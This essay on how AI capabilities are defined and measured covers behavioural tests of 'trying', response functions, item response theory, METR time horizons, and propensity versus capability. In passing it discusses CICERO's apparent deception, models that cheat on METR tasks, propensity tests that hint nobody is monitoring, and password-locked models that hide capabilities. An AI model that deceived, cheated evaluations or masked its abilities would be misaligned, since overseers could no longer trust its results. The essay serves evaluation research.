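A *teleological* explanation explains something by the goal it is directed at, as in "Kevin turned the vase over to see the mark on its base." Philosophers disagree about whether such explanations ultimately depend on causes inside the agent, such as beliefs and intentions. Harding and Sharadin don't take a side, because they judge an explanation by what it predicts. If a model's answer is directed at adding two numbers, changing one of the numbers should change the answer. They call this condition "trying" for convenience, without insisting that the word is accurate.

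They turn the idea into a behavioural test. A model's output is directed at X if and only if:

1. the output changes when someone changes the input in a way that is relevant to X, and
2. the output stays the same when someone changes the input in a way that is irrelevant to X.

Suppose a model outputs 57 when asked for 23 + 34. Changing 23 to 24 is relevant to addition, while replacing the plus sign with the word "plus" is not. Harding and Sharadin compare the plain question with two prompts where an output of 57 would match the sum only by coincidence. One begins by telling the model to output 57 whatever the question, and the other tells it to output a random number between 50 and 60.

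| Prompt that led to 57 | Output if 23 becomes 24 | Output if "+" becomes "plus" | Directed at adding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sum alone | 58 | 57 | Yes |
| "Output 57" and the sum | 57 | 57 | No, because the numbers make no difference |
| "Output a random number" and the sum | Any number from 50 to 60 | Any number from 50 to 60 | No, because the output varies when the sum hasn't changed |

One rewording isn't enough to show whether the model picked its number at random. If it picks evenly among the eleven whole numbers from 50 to 60, it will repeat 57 about one time in eleven. It will repeat 57 after each of three separate rewordings only once in 1,331 times.

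The tester can also directly check the rival explanation, that the model is just obeying the instruction to output 57, by changing the number in the instruction and then replacing "output" with "say". If the explanation is right, the model's output will change with the number but stay the same when the verb changes.

A model can pass the test with wrong answers. If it says 58 for 23 + 34 and 59 for 24 + 34, however the tester words the sums, it is trying to add and failing. The analysis has to allow failed attempts, because if only correct answers counted as attempts, every attempt would succeed by definition and the conditional would be trivially true.

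But the two conditions are too easy to meet. Asked for 23 + 34, a model that multiplied the numbers would answer 782, change to 816 when 23 became 24, and stay at 782 when the tester reworded the sum. It would pass as trying to add, yet Harding and Sharadin list multiplication among the rival explanations that a tester should rule out. A better check is to ask for 24 + 33, since a model that adds will still answer 57, while one that multiplies will change its answer from 782 to 792. Read literally, though, condition 1 would then fail the model that adds, because its output stays the same when both numbers change. The obvious fix is to count a change as relevant only if it changes the correct answer, and to treat the two conditions as the start of a search for the best explanation. Harding and Sharadin allow for this, since they present the test as one way of applying their definition and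 not as part of it.

### From the definition to a procedure

The test becomes part of a procedure for evaluating a model:

1. Decide what the queries are and what counts as success, and generate many queries.
2. Choose several sets of background conditions, and carry out steps 3 and 4 for each.
3. Turn each query into an input and record the model's output.
4. Using a test fixed in advance, discard every output that isn't directed at the task.
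5. If there is a set of background conditions in which the model reliably succeeds on the queries that remain, it has the ability. If there is no such set, it lacks the ability.

Step 4 removes lucky successes as well as refusals. It also removes the 57 that the model gave because someone told it to, so a tester can't make a model count as able to do something by putting the answers in the prompt.

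A claim that a model lacks an ability is harder to support than a claim that it has one. By the definition, a model lacks an ability only if no background conditions would let it succeed, and a tester can try only a few conditions.

Harding and Sharadin recommend comparing models under the conditions in which each does best. Giving two models the same prompt can be unfair because it may work well for one and poorly for the other, as a dim room might hamper one vase expert more than another. Step 4 prevents people from using this approach to cheat.

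They adapt the procedure for people who care about only one setting. An auctioneer might employ Kevin to detect forgeries if every vase that comes in is one he has memorised. Kevin then has the ability in that job but not in general. A model behind a perfect content filter has the general ability but lacks the narrower one. To test a claim about one setting, the tester varies only what could vary there, which for a public chatbot is often just the user's wording.

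### Discarding too much

Errors can arise at step 4. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 sums right, and all 60 right answers pass the test. Of its 40 failures, 30 are refusals and 10 are wrong numbers, 8 of which change when the tester rewords the sum.

| Outputs counted | Success rate |
|---|---|
| All 100 | 60% |
| All except the refusals | 60 of 70 (86%) |
| Only those that pass the behavioural test | 60 of 62 (97%) |

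Leaving out the refusals is reasonable if the question is whether the model can add. The eight unstable answers are harder to judge. The model may have been doing something other than adding, but it may equally be bad at adding and easily confused by a change of wording. The test counts the answers as non-attempts in both cases, so it can exclude failures that would show how weak the model's addition is.

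The model may also attempt only the queries that are easy for it. If all 62 attempts involved numbers below 50, the 97% measures its performance only on those numbers.

Harding and Sharadin recognize the danger and want testers to register the test beforehand. They also warn against crediting a model with an ability in an area where it tries on only a narrow range of queries, and suggest examining the model's internal states in such cases. This warning should be a requirement of the procedure. UNIFORM's outputs change with almost any rewording, so step 4 would discard nearly all of them. If it discarded all of them, UNIFORM would never have tried and failed. Without a minimum number of attempts, UNIFORM could then count as able to do everything, even though the example was meant to show why reliability matters. Publishing how many queries the model received, attempted and answered correctly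 would let readers see how much the result depends on discarding outputs.

Psychometrics, the science of measuring mental abilities, has methods that use every answer and allow for luck. *Position* (2025), a paper arguing that AI evaluations need an explicit theory of capability, describes *cognitive diagnostic models*, which represent a test-taker as having or lacking each of several skills. Answering 3 + 4 − 1, for example, takes both addition and subtraction. In one common version, someone with all the required skills gets the question right except for occasional slips, and anyone else gets it right only by guessing. But a low guessing rate wouldn't fit a language model that copies the answer from its prompt and is right every time, so the tester would still have to vary the input to find out what the model is doing.

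### A model that never tries

According to Harding and Sharadin, training a model to refuse usually leaves its abilities in place. The model attempts harmful tasks less often, but when a clever prompt gets past the training, it succeeds as well as before. They then consider a hypothetical model whose training worked perfectly, so that no prompt would lead it to try to write hate speech. They think we would want to say that training had removed the ability. But it may still be true that the model would write hate speech if it tried, and their analysis would then wrongly credit it with the ability. Lehrer raised the same problem with his example of the man who can't bring himself to take a red sweet.

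Harding and Sharadin make two replies. First, their notion of trying may be too thin for the conditional to be definitely true or false in this case. Second, they borrow from Mandelkern and colleagues the requirement that some suitable action be practically available. They suggest that an action is available to a language model to the extent that the model is likely to produce text that counts as performing it, which would make hate speech unavailable to the perfect refuser.

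This works for the extreme case. But the standard way of turning a model's scores into probabilities gives every token some chance, although some sampling methods cut off the unlikely ones. So real models will mostly have harmful actions available to a very small degree, and the account has no threshold for how small is small enough.

Other conceptions of capability imply the opposite. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes one in which a model can add if it contains a *circuit* (a part of the network that carries out a particular computation) that performs addition, even if that circuit is never active. By this standard, the perfect refuser can still write hate speech if training blocked the circuits that would produce it but didn't remove them.

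Voudouris and colleagues also separate what a system can do from what it attempts, which they call a *propensity*. Their system that never reveals a harmful synthesis route isn't quite the perfect refuser, because they say only that no *safe* test brings the route out, and a forbidden prompt still might. But they treat capabilities and propensities as independent, so a system's lack of any propensity to try something wouldn't by itself imply that it lacks the capability. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) gives some empirical support for measuring the two separately, reporting that capability measures predicted AI systems' performance better when combined with measures of propensity.

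The disagreement makes no practical difference to someone who can reach the model only through prompts, since the perfect refuser will never write hate speech for them. It matters a lot if the developer plans to publish the weights, because anyone could then retrain the model, and a surviving circuit might make that quick and cheap. In that case, it would be dangerous to report that the model is unable to write hate speech.

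### When behaviour doesn't settle it

The behavioural test relies on being able to change the prompt in some ways that matter to the task and in others that don't. Harding and Sharadin concede that some tasks, such as translation, may not allow both, since almost any change to a Welsh sentence changes its correct English translation. In practice this seems less serious than they suggest, because the tester can reword the request from "Translate this into English" to "What does this mean in English?" without changing the Welsh. But condition 2 then needs loosening, because a good translator may translate the same sentence in two different ways. The meaning should stay the same, but the exact words need not.

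Changing the input cannot distinguish between two explanations that predict the same outputs in every situation. A model that always answers one more than the correct sum may be adding and making a consistent mistake, or it may be correctly computing the sum plus one. Harding and Sharadin's own example is the dispute over whether language models understand text or are only sensitive to which words occur together. They recommend humility about such cases and expect that choosing the best explanation will sometimes require looking inside the model.

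*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes Othello-GPT, a model that researchers trained only on records of moves from the board game Othello. They found an internal pattern that corresponded to the state of the board. When they altered the pattern as if one square had changed, the model's next move changed to fit the altered board. This is strong evidence that its moves depend on the position and aren't just common sequences from the records. Later studies found that the model seems to work out the board using many local, sometimes conflicting rules rather than one consistent method. So it was right to credit the model with tracking the board, but a tester who assumed it used one systematic method might have expected it to handle unusual positions better than it does.

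Harding and Sharadin's account has so far received more citations than published criticism. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025), for example, gives it as the philosophical definition of a capability without disputing it.

### Whether the model has to be an agent

On the strict definition of ability, only agents have abilities, so it would seem that we must first establish whether a language model is an agent. Harding and Sharadin try to avoid this question. They call models non-agents but say that their analysis doesn't depend on this, and they point out that people apply "can" and "is able to" to many things that aren't agents. One of Kittle's examples is that a warmer atmosphere is able to hold more moisture. Harding and Sharadin also expect their analysis to still apply if future models become more like agents, because it comes from theories of human ability.

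Kasirzadeh and McGeer, in *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems*, think that the difference between objects and agents matters and that it lies in how they get their powers. A glass doesn't have to do anything to become fragile, but a person learns to ride a bicycle by riding badly, noticing what goes wrong and adjusting. They use "abilities" to mean the powers that agents build up through such practice. In living creatures, these abilities fade without it.

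Following Ryle, Kasirzadeh and McGeer divide these abilities into habits and skills. Someone who recites the alphabet from habit does much the same thing each time, while a skilled mountaineer adapts to each new slope and keeps learning from it. She also understands features of the slope as reasons to do one thing rather than another, which makes her responsible for how well she climbs.

Kasirzadeh and McGeer apply the scheme to two kinds of AI. A chess program that follows fixed rules will lose to the same strategy again and again, because nothing in a game changes its rules. They conclude that it has only the dispositions of an object, however well it plays. A system that uses *reinforcement learning* adjusts itself in response to rewards and penalties. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned partly this way, and they credit such systems with something like an agent's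 abilities. They call these abilities "blended" because they differ from human ones. The abilities don't fade without practice, and engineers can copy them whole into another machine. They can also break down in situations that differ only slightly from training and that wouldn't trouble a person.

Language models don't clearly belong to either group. Kasirzadeh and McGeer mention text generation once, as an example of advanced reinforcement learning, but the 2019 model they cite learned by predicting text. Developers have often trained later chatbots further with rewards based on human preferences, which looks more like practice. After training, the weights normally stay fixed while people use the model. A chatbot can correct itself within a conversation, but the next conversation starts with the same weights, much as the chess program starts its next game with the same rules.

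Harding and Sharadin identify a model by its weights and architecture, so each round of training produces a new model. On their view, comparing training to practice is even stranger, because the model that ends up with the ability did none of the practising.

Practice may explain why a system has an ability, but it can't be necessary for having one. Kasirzadeh and McGeer accept that an exact physical duplicate of a trained animal would have the animal's abilities from the moment it existed. They reply that this tells us little about living creatures, whose abilities need constant upkeep. But they also say that artificial systems don't need this upkeep, so their reply doesn't apply to such systems. A freshly downloaded copy of a language model has whatever abilities the original has.

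### Recent disagreement about agency

Work from the last two years disagrees on whether language models are agents, partly because writers use the concept of agency for different purposes. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, is concerned with moral responsibility and argues that a responsible agent must be committed to what it says and guided by reasons. Keshet holds that a language model only maps inputs to probabilities, and that picking a token at random from those probabilities isn't a choice. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise finds no strong evidence of genuine agency in these systems.

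Chai and Railton (2026) use a less demanding notion of agency, the capacity to act on the world and on or with other agents. They write that developers increasingly rely on AI systems' capacity to exercise some degree of agency. A model that books flights through a web browser could be an agent in their sense but not in Keshet's.

Writers who ask whether these systems have beliefs and desires are more divided. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) surveys theories of belief and desire and concludes that language agents can have both according to almost all of them. Millière and Buckner report an argument by Cappelen and Dever that we have good reason to ascribe beliefs and intentions to a chatbot, because we naturally say that it answered a question, and answering a question presupposes both. People also say that a calculator gives answers, which weakens the argument. Millière and Buckner also note the worry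 that a model's answers shift with the wording of the prompt, whereas beliefs should be fairly stable.

Sceptics can also draw conclusions too quickly. The fact that a model outputs probabilities doesn't rule out a more interesting process behind them. Millière and Buckner warn against a similar inference, that because a model learned by predicting text, predicting text is all it does. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that a model may well learn to represent people's intentions as it learns to predict what they write or to please human raters. That is plausible, but representing someone else's intention is different from having one.

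In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung offers a way to state these disagreements more exactly. He describes a system by how goal-directed and autonomous it is, and by its ability to affect its surroundings directly, plan far ahead and act for reasons. The same language model would score differently on some of these when answering a single question than when running for hours with access to a computer.

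Whether a model has beliefs or counts as an agent makes little difference to whether it can add. A tester can vary the numbers and the wording without knowing whether the model has beliefs, and the results will predict its answers equally well either way. If the word "ability" applies only to agents, the tester can call the same thing a disposition without losing anything.

The claim that a model can *deceive* is different, because deceiving someone normally means intending to mislead them. Harding and Sharadin give an early example, the claim that CICERO, a program Meta built to play the negotiation game Diplomacy, can deceive humans. Whether that is true may depend on whether CICERO can intend anything. *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias* (Rushing, 2024) discusses a rule that some scientists recommend for such cases, which is to treat behaviour as evidence of a cognitive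 capability only if some theoretical feature of the system justifies the inference. An evaluator who accepts the rule can still test whether CICERO's messages reliably lead other players to false beliefs that help it win, and those players have reason to care about that whether or not it counts as deception.

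## Measuring a capability as a response to changing conditions

Harding and Sharadin's procedure gives a yes-or-no answer to whether a model can add. That answer depends on which sums the tester chose, because a model that never gets a two-digit sum wrong may fail most twelve-digit sums. Voudouris and colleagues treat a capability as a disposition, like the fragility of a glass, which we measure by finding out how hard a blow the glass can take. They want testers to measure how the model's success changes as the sums get harder.

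They write this pattern as a *response function*:

p(v | π, θ)

Here v stands for the behaviour of interest, such as giving the right sum. π (pi) stands for the conditions, meaning the measurable features of the task and its setting that affect the behaviour, such as the number of digits. θ (theta) stands for the properties of the system that interact with those conditions. The vertical bar means "given", so the whole expression is the probability that a particular system produces the behaviour under particular conditions. For a glass, v is breaking, π is the force of the blow and θ is the relevant properties of the glass, such as its microstructure.

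A tester who varies one feature and records how often v happens gets a curve, or a surface if several features vary. Franchak and Adolph's curves for walking through doorways were response functions of this kind, with the width of the opening as the varied feature.

### Two systems with the same score

Suppose two systems each attempt 600 additions, 100 at each of six lengths. The results are invented:

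| Digits in each number | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 84% |
| 4 | 100% | 76% |
| 6 | 98% | 66% |
| 8 | 52% | 54% |
| 10 | 8% | 44% |
| 12 | 2% | 36% |
| All 600 sums | 60% | 60% |

The systems would look equal on a benchmark that reported only the average. But an accountant who adds six-digit amounts should choose A, which makes 2 mistakes in 100 sums, while B makes 34. Someone who adds twelve-digit numbers and can check the answers would do better with B, provided its mistakes vary from one attempt to the next.

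The average also depends on the mix of lengths. On a test with only the three shortest lengths, A would score 99% and B 75%. On a test with only the three longest, A would score 21% and B 45%. The curves would stay the same, because each point on them covers a single length. To use Manley and Wasserman's proportions of cases, somebody has to decide in advance how much each kind of case counts, whereas with a response function each user can decide that later.

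A curve can also be used to predict performance on untested sums. If B's odds of success keep falling at the rate they did between 2 and 12 digits, B should get about one in twelve 20-digit sums right.

Longer numbers usually involve more carrying, so the carrying may be causing the failures rather than the length. A tester can check this by varying the carrying while keeping the length the same. For example, adding 44,444 and 33,333 needs no carrying, while adding 77,777 and 66,666 needs it in every column. Voudouris and colleagues sketch an arithmetic test that varies the number of steps, the length of the numbers and the complexity of the carrying.

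### Demands and incentives

Digits and carrying are *demands*, features that make a task harder. Voudouris and colleagues distinguish them from *incentives*, which make a system more or less inclined to do something without making it harder to do. Examples are a user's claim to have a good reason for a request, or a hint that nobody is monitoring the conversation. They use the same formula for a capability, which is a disposition whose probability of showing itself varies with demands, and a propensity, which is one whose probability varies with incentives.

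For a propensity, they suggest measuring how often a system gives forbidden practical advice as the user's moral justification, apparent need and signs of oversight vary. They call this a propensity for honesty, but a system can honestly refuse such a request or honestly comply with it, so a tester who wanted to measure honesty would have to record something else. This is a small slip in an example they call deliberately simple, but it shows how easily v can fail to match the word people use for it.

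The measurement itself has four steps:

1. Say which bearer the test is about.
2. Form a hypothesis about which features of the task or the situation make the behaviour more or less likely.
3. Find a way to measure those features, and place every task on the resulting scale before running the system.
4. Vary the features, run the system many times at each setting, and estimate the probability of the behaviour.

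Testers have to set the scale of difficulty before they see the results. If they called a sum hard because the system failed it, "the system fails at hard sums" would be true by definition. Voudouris and colleagues expect the first hypotheses to be partly wrong. They point out that people made progress in measuring temperature while holding mistaken theories of heat, because they stated their assumptions and could correct them.

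### A cup of tea at 62.5%

Voudouris and colleagues compare the usual benchmark score to a bad thermometer. In their example, someone who knows nothing about how liquids expand wants to find out how hot a cup of tea is. They dip in several glass tubes of unknown liquids, each with a single mark on it, then a piece of chocolate, then their own hand and a friend's. Each time, they record whether the liquid passed the mark, the chocolate melted or the hand flinched. Five of the eight indicators react, so they report the tea's temperature as 62.5%.

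The 62.5% figure has some use, since hotter tea would set off more of the indicators. But a different collection of tubes and hands might put the same tea at 25%, and nobody could work out from 62.5% whether the tea would melt a candle. Voudouris and colleagues think a score of 62.5% on MATH, a set of 12,500 competition problems, has the same defects when used to measure mathematical capability.

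An average score is the right measure for some purposes. If a company knows what mix of problems its customers send, it can build a test with the same mix, and the average will predict what share the model gets right. Voudouris and colleagues accept this for representative samples, but few benchmarks are close to representative. They cite a review of 445 language-model benchmarks in which over a quarter used whatever items were convenient, and fewer than one in six used any statistical test to support their comparisons.

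They are just as critical of *red-teaming*, in which testers write prompts meant to provoke harmful behaviour, because a handful of worst cases can't show whether a system misbehaves only under contrived pressure or would do so often. That is a fair criticism if red-teaming is used to measure propensity. But one clear case may be enough to show that the system can produce the harmful output at all, just as one breakage proves that a glass was breakable.

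### When difficulty depends on who took the test

Psychologists have a more refined method than averaging, called *item response theory*, which gives each question its own difficulty and each test-taker an ability. Its simplest version is the Rasch model:

p = exp(θ − b) / (1 + exp(θ − b))

Here p is the probability of a right answer, θ is the ability of the test-taker, b is the difficulty of the question, and exp(x) is the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. When ability equals difficulty, the probability is 50%. It rises to 73% when ability is one unit above difficulty and falls to 27% when ability is one unit below.

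This looks like a response function with b in the place of π. Voudouris and colleagues object that most AI researchers who use the method estimate every θ and every b together from a table of which systems got which questions right. A high b then means only that many of those systems failed the question. Two questions with the same b may require different skills, and nobody can deliberately write a new question with a b of 2.

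A system's ability score also depends on which other systems were used to calibrate the test. Suppose researchers calibrate a test on a group of systems, all with abilities of about 0, that get 73% of long sums and 27% of Welsh translations right. The sums then have a difficulty of −1 and the translations a difficulty of +1. System X takes only the sums and gets half right, so its ability must equal their difficulty, −1. System Y takes only the translations and gets half right, so its ability is +1, and it appears far more able than X. If the calibration group had instead got 27% of the sums and 73% of the translations right, the same answers from X and Y would have given X a score of +1 and Y a score of −1.

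When all the systems answer the same questions, the Rasch model ranks them by the number they get right, so adding or removing other systems can't reverse their order. It can still change how far apart they appear. Researchers could keep the estimates from shifting by fixing the difficulties of some reference questions, but those difficulties would still depend on which systems took the test first.

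Voudouris and colleagues do not object to the formula itself. In research on human memory, psychologists use a theory to predict which lists will be hard to recall, then use similar models to make the measurement more precise. The linear logistic test model, an extension of item response theory, also lets researchers relate difficulty to features of the task.

### Fixing the demands beforehand

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, tried to do this for a large share of the tasks given to language models. They wrote 18 scales, each running from 0, for a question that doesn't require what the scale measures, to 5 and above. Eleven scales cover cognitive demands such as logical reasoning, five cover fields of knowledge, and two cover how unusual a question is and how long a competent person would need for it. José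 Hernández-Orallo co-wrote both this paper and the one by Voudouris and colleagues.

The language model GPT-4o then rated 16,108 questions, drawn from 20 benchmarks, on every scale. On a sample of questions, its ratings agreed closely with the consensus of five people. Finally, 15 language models answered the questions.

A question that demands a lot of chemistry may demand even more logic, so a model's failure on it is weak evidence about its knowledge of chemistry. Zhou and colleagues therefore drew the curve for each scale using only the questions on which no other demand was higher. For Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, that left about 3,800 questions on the scale for knowledge of natural science, and the model got 62% of them right. Its success rate fell as the level of demand rose, and the fitted curve crossed 50% at level 4.3, which they took as the model's ability.

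They point out that anyone could push the 62% below 40% by repeating the 699 hardest questions 500 times. The ability would remain 4.3 because the success rate at each level would stay the same. A change in the mix of levels therefore doesn't affect the ability figure. But the figure would change if someone replaced the level-5 questions with others that also rate a 5 but are harder in some way the scales don't capture.

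Zhou and colleagues also used the ratings to predict whether each model would answer a given question correctly. They measured how often a question the model got right received a higher predicted probability of success than one it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5. On questions from familiar tasks, the ratings and a language model fine-tuned to make the same predictions both scored 0.84 on average. On tasks that were not in the training data, the ratings scored 0.81 and the fine-tuned model 0.79. On entirely new benchmarks, the scores were 0.75 and 0.69.

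The paper later appeared in *Nature*. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the work, reports that the predictions were about 88% accurate for models such as GPT-4o. GPT-4o answered 71% of the 2025 questions correctly, so someone who predicted success every time would have been right equally often. The predictions improve on that baseline, but by less than the 88% figure alone might suggest. According to Microsoft, the ratings also help to explain why researchers disagree about whether models can reason. Tests described as "reasoning" tests differ so much in their demands that one model can score above 90% on some and below 15% on others.

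The method is weakest at the top of the scales. Few questions were above level 5, and the best models got many of the level-5 questions right, so the data don't include the point where those models' success rate drops to 50%. To make each curve come down, Zhou and colleagues added an artificial point with zero success at level 20 and gave it half of the total weight. An ability score of 6 therefore depends a good deal on this assumption, unlike a score of 4.3, which is based mostly on questions the model answered.

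### Task length as a demand

The best-known response curve in AI evaluation uses only one demand, the time a skilled person needs for a task. METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI systems, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A system's *50% time horizon* is the task length, measured in human working time, at which it has a 50% success rate. The paper put the horizon of OpenAI's model o3 at about 110 minutes and found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

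METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the testers arrive at such a figure. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The testers pay professionals to do them with the same instructions and tools as the AI systems, and each system attempts every task several times. The testers then fit a curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the task's length, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve crosses 80%.

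Two horizons are enough to recover the whole curve. On METR's original set of tasks, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes) and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. The curve has the form

p = 1 / (1 + exp(β × log₂(t / 289)))

where t is the length of the task in minutes and β is the slope. The expression log₂(t / 289) counts how many times 289 minutes must double to reach t, and it is negative for shorter tasks.

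We can calculate β from the 80% horizon. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so β × log₂(289 / 27) must equal the natural logarithm of 4. Getting from 27 minutes to 289 takes 3.42 doublings, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386, so β = 1.386 / 3.42, or about 0.41. Every time a task doubles in length, the model's odds of success fall by a third.

A task of 8 hours is 480 minutes, which is 0.73 doublings beyond the 50% horizon. The odds there are exp(−0.41 × 0.73), or about 0.74 to 1, so the model should succeed about 43% of the time. The same calculation gives the rest of the curve:

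| Time a skilled person needs | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 2 hours | 63% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 16 hours | 33% |

This model's success rate falls much more gradually with task length than the figure "4 hours 49 minutes" alone might suggest. The curve implies that it fails more than a few one-hour tasks and completes some that would take a person a full day. Taken literally, it also implies that the model is 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person about seven seconds or less. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because a few faulty tasks or a small change of method would alter them too much.

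Even the 50% horizon depends on the choice of tasks. GPT-5's was about 2 hours 17 minutes on the original set and 3 hours 34 minutes on the larger set METR adopted in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). The same change raised Claude Opus 4.5's horizon to 5 hours 20 minutes. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. METR also has to decide how to score runs in which a model cheats, and the right method is disputed.

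Later models have reached the limit of what the tasks can measure. METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, is about 12 hours. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks, so that figure is best read as a lower bound.

### Can one feature be both a demand and an incentive?

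A single change of conditions can affect both capabilities and propensities. A longer task is harder, but it may also lead a system trained to be brief to stop early. A user's elaborate moral justification may make a model more willing to help, and it may also contain details that make the answer easier to find. Capabilities and propensities may still be independent in principle, as Voudouris and colleagues hold.

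The response function alone can't show whether a change in conditions affected a model's propensity or its capability. Suppose that adding an urgent plea to a request raises the share of correct but forbidden answers from 5% to 20%. Perhaps the model now tries in 40% of cases instead of 10%, and half of its attempts still succeed. Or perhaps it tries in 40% of cases either way, and the plea raises its success rate per attempt from one in eight to one in two. The first explanation concerns propensity and the second capability, but both predict the same share of correct answers. To distinguish them, a tester has to record attempts as well as successes, which requires something like Harding and Sharadin's test of whether an answer is directed at the task.

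*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* deals with tasks where too much of a propensity is as bad as too little. In one of its tests, half of the questions have no answer in the passage that comes with them. An overcautious model declines to answer questions it could have answered, while an overconfident one makes up answers to the rest. The paper represents the probability of success on such a task as

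P = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

Here θ is the strength of the system's propensity, and l and u are the lower and upper limits of the range that suits the task. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) is the same S-shaped curve as in the Rasch model. The parameter a sets how steep the curve is, and the factor A raises the peak to 1. Success is most likely in the middle of the range, about 50% likely at either limit, and very unlikely far outside it. If no amount of the propensity is too much for the task, the upper limit disappears and an ordinary capability curve remains.

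Adding propensities to the 18 demands of Zhou and colleagues improved predictions only slightly. On six ordinary benchmarks, the prediction score rose by 0.019 for benchmarks the predictor hadn't seen, and by a statistically insignificant 0.0015 for familiar ones. A tester who ignores propensities can therefore predict results on ordinary exam questions almost as well. Ignoring them may matter more for requests that a model has been trained to refuse, where willingness may decide most of the outcome.

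### Features that nobody thought of

METR's measure meets one of Voudouris and colleagues' conditions very well, because testers can time people on the tasks without running any AI system. But the features that make a task slow for people may differ from those that make it hard for a model. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, close to GPT-5's 50% horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

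If length were all that mattered, GPT-5 would have had roughly a 50% chance of success on each attempt at those tasks. METR usually runs six attempts per task, and six coin tosses all land the same way only 1 time in 32, so the model should have succeeded every time or failed every time on about 3% of the tasks. It actually did so on about two thirds of them. Something other than length therefore decides which of these tasks GPT-5 can do, and a buyer with one particular two-hour task needs to know what that is.

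This kind of check works for any proposed list of demands. If tasks that match on every listed feature keep getting opposite results, the list is missing something. Voudouris and colleagues would count finding this gap as progress, since they regard the search for the right features as the main remaining scientific work. That is reasonable, but it means most capability figures will be provisional for some time.

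Placing tasks on a scale is difficult even when the features are known. In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model write questions for 28 propensities, each question intended for a certain range on a seven-level scale. A second model then rated the questions without seeing the intended ranges. Its ratings matched the intended ranges exactly for only 30.5% of the questions, but were within one level at both ends for 83.2%. Ratings like these can separate easy questions from hard ones, but a claim that depends on the difference between level 2 and level 3 needs better evidence.

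### From safe tasks to dangerous ones

Response functions are appealing largely because they might let us predict how a system would perform on tasks too dangerous to set. Voudouris and colleagues propose finding demands that harmless and harmful tasks share, measuring how performance varies with those demands on the harmless tasks, and extrapolating to the harmful ones. For a cyberattack, the demands might be how many weaknesses the attacker has to combine, how new they are and how much specialist knowledge they require. A tester could vary all three in a practice network without attacking anyone's real systems.

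The comparison with engineers who estimate a material's strength without breaking it makes the plan to infer dangerous capabilities from safe ones look better supported than it is. Engineers ordinarily measure tensile strength by pulling a sample until it snaps, because the way steel stretches under a light load doesn't reveal the load at which it will fail. They can then estimate the strength of a beam without breaking it because it is made of the same steel. An evaluator using this plan has no earlier test in which the dangerous capability was measured directly.

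Predictions get worse on new tests even when all the tests are harmless. Zhou and colleagues' ratings predicted the answers of OpenAI's o1 with a score of 0.85 on familiar tasks and 0.71 on new benchmarks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the time-horizon method from software to areas such as self-driving and operating a computer. It found that horizons grew at similar rates in other fields but had very different lengths, and METR expects them to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. A 16-hour horizon in software is therefore not a direct estimate of the length of laboratory task the same model could complete.

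Dangerous tasks also differ from safe ones in how developers treat them. If a company removes papers on virology from the training data, its model may do well on every harmless biology question and still lack what it would need to design a virus. A curve based on the harmless questions would overestimate the danger. If a model has had extra training in finding software flaws, a curve based only on ordinary programming tasks would underestimate the danger.

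An evaluator can test part of the assumption without asking the model anything dangerous. Before using a curve from general chemistry to judge a model's knowledge of nerve agents, they could check whether it correctly predicts the model's results in a harmless speciality with similar demands, such as the chemistry of dyes. If the prediction fails for dyes, there is little reason to trust the curve for nerve agents. Success would make the extrapolation to nerve agents more credible, though it could still fail if the developer had kept nerve agents out of the training data and left dyes in.

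## What hides a capability in a test, and what imitates one

When a model refuses to explain how to pick a lock, the tester doesn't find out whether it could have explained it. A model can also do well on a test without having the capability, for example because the questions and answers were in its training data. Both problems affect response curves as much as simple averages, because both are calculated from test results. The problems resemble the masks, finks and mimics that philosophers describe using examples such as glasses and wires, though some cases are closer than others.

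### Refusals and unsuitable prompts

An unsuitable prompt can make a language model's answers worse without changing its weights, much as packing keeps a glass from breaking without making it less fragile. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) mentions an earlier finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. The models could still give better answers, and did when users left out that introduction.

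Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model *exhibits* a capability if it gives good answers across a representative set of inputs. It *possesses* the capability if some reasonable prompt would lead it to exhibit the capability, and a prompt is reasonable only if it doesn't supply the capability itself. When testing whether a model can translate French words, a tester may ask it to imitate a professional translator but may not include a French dictionary in the prompt. If a permitted change to the prompt produces good answers, the old prompt was masking the capability.

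Training a model to refuse is a less clear case of masking because it changes the weights of the model that has the capability. It still resembles a mask if it only blocks the answer and leaves the knowledge in place.

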